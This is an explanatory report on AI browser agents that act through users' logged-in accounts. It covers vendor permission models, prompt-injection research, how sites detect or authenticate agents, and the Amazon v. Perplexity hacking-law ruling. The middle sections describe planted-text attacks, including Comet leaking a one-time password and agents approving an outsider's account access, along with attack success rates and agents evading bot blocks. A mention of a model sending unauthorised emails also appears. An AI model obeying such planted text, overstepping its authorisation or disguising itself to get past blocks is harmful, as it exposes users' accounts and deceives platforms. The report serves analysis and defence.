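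A separate browser is safer for a user who has many accounts open, because she chooses which ones the agent can use. If she signs in only to LinkedIn there, the agent can't open her mailbox. This is about the closest a browser session comes to an API scope, but it limits access by account and can't separate permission to read from permission to send.

She also doesn't have to tell the model her password. She types it into a form that sends it directly to the remote browser, and OpenAI says it doesn't store the password. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI began letting its always-on agents, called dots, sign in with saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

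This resolves an old complaint about password sharing, since the outside company doesn't keep a copy of the password. Access is still broad, however. A dot that signs in to a mailbox to find one receipt can read everything there and send mail from the account until the session ends.

### When the agent has to ask

OpenAI has relaxed its precautions for email. According to its 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an early browser agent, the user had to supervise the agent in "Watch Mode" on high-risk websites such as email. The later ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn, had a similar requirement for certain sites. When OpenAI's cloud browser appeared in July 2026, it wasn't allowed to sign in to websites. OpenAI lifted that restriction in late August, as Notebookcheck reported, and a task can now continue after the user has closed her computer.

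Instead of requiring constant supervision, the cloud browser asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. OpenAI's help page gives bookings and payments as examples. Sending an email is also hard to reverse, but the page doesn't list it. The rules for the desktop app are clearer. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* includes sending messages on the user's behalf among the actions that need confirmation.

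OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that the user can set and a separate check before the agent acts. Xcelcor reports that users must carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as changing a password or transferring money.

Anthropic's default is looser for messages. The company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, describes three modes. In the first, Claude asks before each action. In the second, it works without stopping while an automatic check blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. In the third, nothing checks its actions. The second mode is the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel.

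Claude needs the user's explicit permission in every mode for some actions, such as granting authorisations and entering sensitive information into a website. Others are forbidden outright, including purchases and permanently deleting emails. Sending a message is on neither list, so under the default setting Claude may send one without asking, unless the check flags the message. Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude closely, or switch to approving each action, when it sends messages as them. In Anthropic's Gmail connector, by contrast, Claude asks before sending by default.

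Anthropic doesn't treat mail and social sites as specially dangerous either. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult and piracy sites among the sites Claude can't open, and says Claude asks before opening financial ones. It also advises people to avoid sites with material from unknown users, but inboxes and social feeds consist largely of such material.

When Google launched auto browse, its agent for Chrome, in January 2026, it said the agent would pause for confirmation before posting on social media. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a stricter limit in Google's assistant, Gemini, which replied to the reviewer that it couldn't send messages directly.

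In 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. As Hossen recounts, a user asked Comet to summarise a public page, and the agent followed instructions in a stranger's comment there. It opened the user's mailbox, where she was signed in, copied out a one-time password and posted it in reply. No single scope would have covered both reading the secret in one account and publishing it in another.

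An approval step is harder to build for an agent that uses the screen than for one that uses a connector. A connector has a specific tool for sending email, so its software can stop every call to that tool and show the user the recipient and text. A browser agent sends email by clicking, so its developer has to work out from the page whether a click will send a message or only open a menu, on any website the user might visit. That is probably why OpenAI says its cloud browser is "designed to" ask for approval, which is a weaker guarantee than a server that refuses to send mail when the token lacks Mail.Send.

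### How reliably agents post, and how often planted text misleads them

Agents that use the screen can now complete tasks on simple pages. All seven in Wang's study completed all three tasks, including one that required finding a forum thread, reading it and writing a long reply. The agents were Atlas and ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per agent across the three tasks.

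The result somewhat overstates how well the agents perform. Wang and colleagues left out Google's Project Mariner because it couldn't complete the tasks, and they built the website themselves. In a real mailbox, more can go wrong, such as when two contacts have the same name. The study also didn't measure the quality of the replies.

An agent may also send something nobody asked for. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic described its Opus 4.6 model as "too eager", with examples that included unauthorised emails. The examples came from coding sessions, but a model that sends email unprompted there might well do so in a browser.

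Companies report that attacks using planted text now succeed much less often. The same paper cites Anthropic's report that such attacks on browser use succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.6, down from 49.36% with Sonnet 4.5.

Independent attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. For each task, the attacker started with a fixed piece of planted text and, if that failed, revised it based on how the agent responded, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded against four of the agents.

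| Model | Fixed text | Revised text, all goals | Revised text, goal is a false answer | Revised text, goal is to change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to sending, because a sent message changes something in an application. Sonnet 5's rate in that column is 7.9%, far below the headline figure of 30.7% but still too high for an agent that works unattended in a mailbox that anyone with the address can write to. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models now, so current rates may be lower.

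All 73 attacks in Hossen's tests succeeded, although the attack text was fixed and the tests covered only two of the models in the table, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one version, a user asked the agent to summarise a page about a billing export. A note on the page said the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, so the agent followed the link and approved an outside application's access to the account. None of the 92 runs with a harmless note led to an approval or similar change.

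The difference from *BrowseSafe++* may arise because Hossen's note described the approval as a step in the agent's task and contained no instruction to ignore that task. An attack worded this way is harder for a model to recognise.

Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but this helped only partly, and 7 of 10 attacks on Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. Anthropic requires Claude in Chrome to get explicit permission before granting authorisations, which addresses this danger more directly, provided that the extension recognises that clicking the approval button grants one.

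This kind of approval is also harder to undo than a stray email. The outside application now has its own access, which remains after the agent is signed out. The user has to notice the application in her account settings and withdraw its permission there.

Planted text is already common on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found it on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65% had contained it then too. It was rarer on the most popular sites, which is mildly reassuring for an agent that stays on well-known websites. This is much less reassuring for an agent that reads mail, because an attacker can put text in a user's inbox on even a very popular service by sending an email.

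### Unofficial clients for personal accounts

Some people connect an agent to their personal WhatsApp through an unofficial client, which links to the account as an extra device, as WhatsApp's own web version does. OpenClaw, the platform Varonis used for its test agent, supports this. The agent can then read the user's chats and message her contacts as her, without needing a browser or a scope.

The user takes most of the risk. WhatsApp forbids unofficial clients and may suspend or permanently ban accounts that use them. Discord prohibits software from running an ordinary user's account and may close the account. A developer who breaks an API's rules can lose an application's access, but someone whose personal account is banned loses a way of reaching family, perhaps because of a few messages an agent sent.

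Bans are a crude substitute for permissions because WhatsApp can't let such an agent read messages while blocking it from replying. It doesn't recognise the agent as separate from the user. Telegram, by contrast, publishes an API for building complete alternative clients, so connecting one doesn't in itself break its rules, although Telegram still acts against spam.

### Whether sites can tell agents from people

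A platform that wanted separate rules for agents in logged-in sessions would first have to detect them. Under controlled conditions, Wang and colleagues trained software to distinguish agents from 56 students by how they typed, scrolled and used the mouse. The software made almost no mistakes on the kinds of task it was trained on.

On an unfamiliar kind of task, the detection software's F1 score fell from over 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. When the software could also use technical details of the visitor's browser, it scored at least 0.93. The researchers expect detection to get harder as agents behave more like people.

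Existing tools do worse. Wang's team switched on the free controls for blocking AI bots offered by Cloudflare, whose services protect a large share of websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, likewise found that all six agents they studied could be distinguished from people, yet some got past every defence tested.

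Many detectors miss AI agents partly because they sort visitors into only two groups, humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three such detectors misclassified between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents as human. Adding AI agents as a third group solved this problem in that test.

Even if a mail service could detect agents perfectly, it would be hard to decide whether to block them, because most would be working for the account's owner. Real detectors also make mistakes, and one that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would inconvenience a million people at a service with a billion users. Instead of blocking the session, the service might reasonably ask for an extra confirmation before sending, but it would have to make sure that the agent couldn't click through the confirmation too.

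### Agents that identify themselves

Sites would have less need to detect agents if agents identified themselves. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each web request. It also publishes a matching public key, which sites use to check the signature. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests this way, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the earlier agent also signed every request.

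A signature on the agent's requests could restore some of the limits lost when it uses the user's session. A mail service that recognised ChatGPT's agent this way could let it open messages but not send them. HUMAN, which sells bot detection, already provides part of this by letting websites set permissions for ChatGPT's agent. But the signature only identifies which company's agent made the request, so the service still couldn't tell whether the user wanted the message sent.

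The scheme also depends on cooperation from both sides. A valid signature is good evidence that an agent is present, but an unsigned request could come from a person or an agent, because people's browsers don't sign requests and some agents don't either. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that didn't take part as of May 2026, and agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign.

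Agent companies have a reason not to identify their agents, since a site can easily block an agent that identifies itself. In Wang's test of Cloudflare, an agent that identified itself was fully blocked, while the others finished their tasks. Amazon's complaints in its lawsuit against Perplexity include Comet's failure to identify itself. A company may still prefer to sign its agent's requests if important sites admit only signed agents. OpenAI gives site owners instructions for letting its cloud browser in.

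WebMCP, another proposed standard, lets a website offer tools to an agent while the user is signed in. In ChatGPT's desktop browser, the user can see which tools a page provides and whether they read information or make changes. A mail site could offer tools for searching but not for sending. This would resemble a read permission, but ChatGPT may go back to ordinary clicking when no suitable tool exists.

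Hossen proposes a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the approvals that the user's task allows, and it rejects any others. In his tests, the check stopped all 70 attacks, even though the agents sent the unauthorized request every time, and it let through every approval that a task had named. As with PAuth, the agent can't override the decision. However, the check requires the agent's developer and the service to agree on how to pass on the task, and Hossen tested it only on a server he had built.

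### Why many agents stay with the API

Using the screen is often worse for the developer too. A connector can send an email with one call, whereas a browser agent needs the model for every click. After TechRadar's reviewer clicked "Allow", the email from ChatGPT's connector arrived within seconds, while many of the tasks in Wang's study took minutes. A redesigned page can also confuse a browser agent, whereas platforms usually warn developers before changing an API.

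OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app when one can do the task, and ChatGPT may choose the app without being told. Scopes apply as usual when it uses the app. But TechRadar's reviewer couldn't get the connector to attach a file, and a small failure like that might lead someone to let the agent use the website instead.

Many agents, such as a hotel's WhatsApp agent or a program that emails weekly reports, run on a server with no browser, no screen and no one signed in. Unless their developers give them other tools, the API's permissions and limits apply to everything they send.

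Companies can also stop their employees' agents from working through the screen. Anthropic lets administrators on its business plans list the sites Claude may or may not open in Chrome, so an employer could block webmail and leave the Gmail connector on. Employers that manage their staff's computers can prevent them from installing browser extensions at all.

Rules of that kind don't affect a cloud browser, because it doesn't run on the employee's computer. To stop her from signing it in to her work mailbox, the company has to control the login itself, for example by accepting logins only from devices it manages. Microsoft offers such a setting for company accounts, but private accounts generally have nothing like it.

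## Can a platform legally keep out an agent that uses its owner's login?

A platform can forbid agents in its terms of service, try to block them and close the accounts of people who use them. But in the western United States it probably can't use the federal anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that runs in the user's own browser. A federal appeals court took that view in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The court's reasoning depended on where Perplexity's software ran, so an agent that runs in a company's cloud browser may well have less protection.

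### What counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1984. At first it protected only government computers and those holding financial or national security data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer". That term now includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, so it covers practically every mail or social media server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it.

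According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they had, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also prove losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court defines access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Authorisation is permission to enter. It is unclear whose permission an agent needs, because the account belongs to the user but the servers belong to the platform. A large company can easily meet the loss threshold. In Amazon's case, the trial judge counted the hours employees had spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's agent.

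### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The closest precedent for agents that send messages is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008 it offered a reward to users who recruited others. If a user agreed to take part, Power triggered an invitation to her friends within Facebook.

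Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked the internet address Power's computers were using. Power switched to other addresses and carried on, so Facebook sued.

The court held Power liable under the CFAA, but only for what it did after the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent also allowed it to access Facebook's computers. The judges likened that consent to letting a friend log on to an email account. Once Facebook told Power to stop, the users' consent was no longer enough.

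To explain why, the judges imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out and ban him, and the key doesn't entitle him to return. The judges added that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the Act. Facebook won because it had directly withdrawn Power's permission.

If the same rule applied to every agent, a platform could make an agent's developer liable for hacking just by sending the developer a letter, even if users wanted the agent's help.

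### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon sent such a letter to Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users while they are signed in to Amazon. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's central complaint was that the assistant didn't identify itself. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text describing the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use a string showing that an AI agent was active, though such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant.

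Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself after an early block.

In its letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity said that login details stayed on the user's device (Sriram and Nair, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

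In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. She had indicated at a hearing that it was a close call. In a short written ruling, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This is much the same distinction as in Power Ventures.

The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days to let Perplexity appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it, so it seems never to have taken effect.

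### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. The three judges held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, so they did not decide whose authorisation counted.

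They relied on how the assistant works:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which again contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and the assistant is neither. He treated the assistant as a tool with which the user entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in his view that didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

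Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. This is a fair description of the software, since a user may only ask for batteries and Perplexity's model then chooses what to click. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. That comparison understates how much the assistant chooses without the user's direction.

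Perplexity's reliance on the rule of lenity was a stronger argument. Under that rule, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The court also applies it to civil suits under the CFAA, because the law's words must mean the same in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's computers was a crime, its customers might also be guilty of helping to commit it. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with a browser assistant.

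The court found Power Ventures a poor match. Smith wrote that the cases differed in several respects but explained only one, that the earlier judges had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on authorisation. He acknowledged that their description implied such access. The distinction is legally sound because a court isn't bound by a point that nobody argued. But the older ruling still stands, so a company that does access a platform's computers can't rely on its users' consent after the platform tells it to stop.

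Perplexity also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a trial court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally and passed it to the company. The court declined to apply the CFAA because the extension only collected what users had already received and didn't communicate with Facebook's servers. Smith found this case an imperfect match too, because Comet's assistant also acts on the site.

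Amazon arguably had a better case under the California law, which also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. Perplexity could be said to have done that through its instructions. The court briefly addressed this point, holding that the user was still the one who accessed Amazon.

### The limits of the ruling, and what followed

The court's ruling covers only "access" under the two anti-hacking laws, for this assistant on this website, on the evidence it had seen. The court stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access, and what counts as loss. It was reviewing a temporary order, so the case went back to the trial court.

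Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. If Amazon can show that the servers do more than the judges believed, a court could rule differently on access. No court seems to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

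### Agents that send email or post

The court considered only shopping, but by inference its reasoning should also cover an agent that sends messages from the user's own computer. If a user asks Comet to answer a client in Gmail, her browser, already signed in, opens the mailbox and sends the reply, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, has accessed Google's computers, so a written demand from Google that Perplexity stop would make no difference under the CFAA.

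The argument would be weaker if the developer used the account for its own purposes. Power had designed its campaign to win customers. A developer whose agent added a line to every email inviting the recipient to try the product would look more like Power than one whose agent wrote only what the user asked for.

The question is harder when planted text leads an agent to forward a user's client list to a stranger. The court described the user as carrying out "specific acts" with the assistant's help, which hardly fits this situation. But that wouldn't necessarily mean the developer had accessed the mailbox, and the stranger seems a more natural defendant.

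When an agent uses the API, the developer's servers often contact the mail service directly, so the developer probably does access the service and needs its authorisation. Google gives that authorisation when it lets an application use its API, and can withdraw it. A developer that evaded the withdrawal and kept sending users' mail would be in much the same position as Power. The anti-hacking law may therefore give a platform more power over a developer that uses its official API than over one that works through the user's browser, although the API also gives the platform scopes and the other controls described earlier.

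### Agents in a company's cloud

The ruling may not protect an agent that works in a cloud browser, because the machine contacting the platform then belongs to the company that runs the agent. For example, Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine (a software version of a separate computer) in Meta's cloud and uses a browser there, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can also send emails autonomously and keep working in the background, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

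When Muse or OpenAI's cloud browser opens a mailbox, the mail service receives the request from the agent company's data centre. Power's computers connected to Facebook in the same way, so Facebook could try to block their IP address.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse has a dedicated machine and its user decides how much access to give it. Meta could reasonably argue that the user is in effect renting a computer, and that the agent is still the user's tool even though it runs remotely. That argument is persuasive when the user gives an instruction and watches the agent follow it, but less so when the agent works unattended for hours and decides for itself whom to email. A platform would probably have a better case against a cloud agent than Amazon had against Comet, but no court appears to have decided the question.

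Amazon's response to Muse so far has been to block it. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse users a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating its Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that Amazon also accuses Muse of not identifying itself and of appearing to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Meta, then called Facebook, was the platform trying to keep out another company's software in the Power Ventures case, which it won.

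### What platforms can still do

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Breach of contract is easier to prove than hacking, because a platform only has to show that someone agreed to a rule against agents and broke it. But the person who agreed is usually the user, and few companies want to sue their customers. A developer that never accepted the terms may not be bound by them, though the platform could perhaps sue it for inducing users to break them.

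Suspending the account is the more practical contractual remedy, because it requires neither a court nor proof of a $5,000 loss. But the user suffers most, as with WhatsApp's bans on unofficial clients. If her Gmail account is suspended, she could lose years of correspondence and the address she uses to log in to other services, so a mail provider would have good reason to warn her first or block only the agent.

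Suspension might also make the anti-hacking law apply again. If the user counts as the one accessing the platform, a banned user who has her agent return under a new account may herself be acting without authorisation. Such a case is unlikely, at least against someone who only broke a rule against agents, because the judges were reluctant to criminalise ordinary users.

A platform doesn't need a legal claim to block an agent by technical means, but it must be able to detect the agent. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on access, so it didn't decide whether evading a block is unlawful. Developers therefore can't assume they may disguise their agents.

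For an injunction on other grounds, a platform would normally still need to show harm. Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. It said Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, which the court considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. A mail service might have a stronger case if it could point to spam or stolen correspondence that a particular agent had sent.

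### Who should decide

Perplexity's best argument is that a person may choose who helps her. Payments Dive quotes its claim that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". This argument is stronger for email than for shopping, since people have long had secretaries answer their letters without needing the post office's permission. Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising and its own AI tools from competition. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's reading of the law would also discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information from websites.

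Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves and respect a service's decision not to take part, as Amazon says food delivery apps do with restaurants. A user's right to an assistant doesn't justify the assistant passing for a human. Perplexity can reply that Amazon would block any agent that identified itself, which is probably true. But even a mail service that welcomes agents has to recognise them if it wants to limit what they do.

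The ruling binds federal courts only in the western states, which include the home states of Google, Meta and Microsoft, so courts elsewhere may decide differently. Federal courts in Texas, where X is based, can read the Act more broadly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access, and a court might apply that to a company whose servers control the agent's clicks. In the European Union, competition law can also limit a dominant platform's power to exclude rival assistants, as the Commission's WhatsApp order showed.
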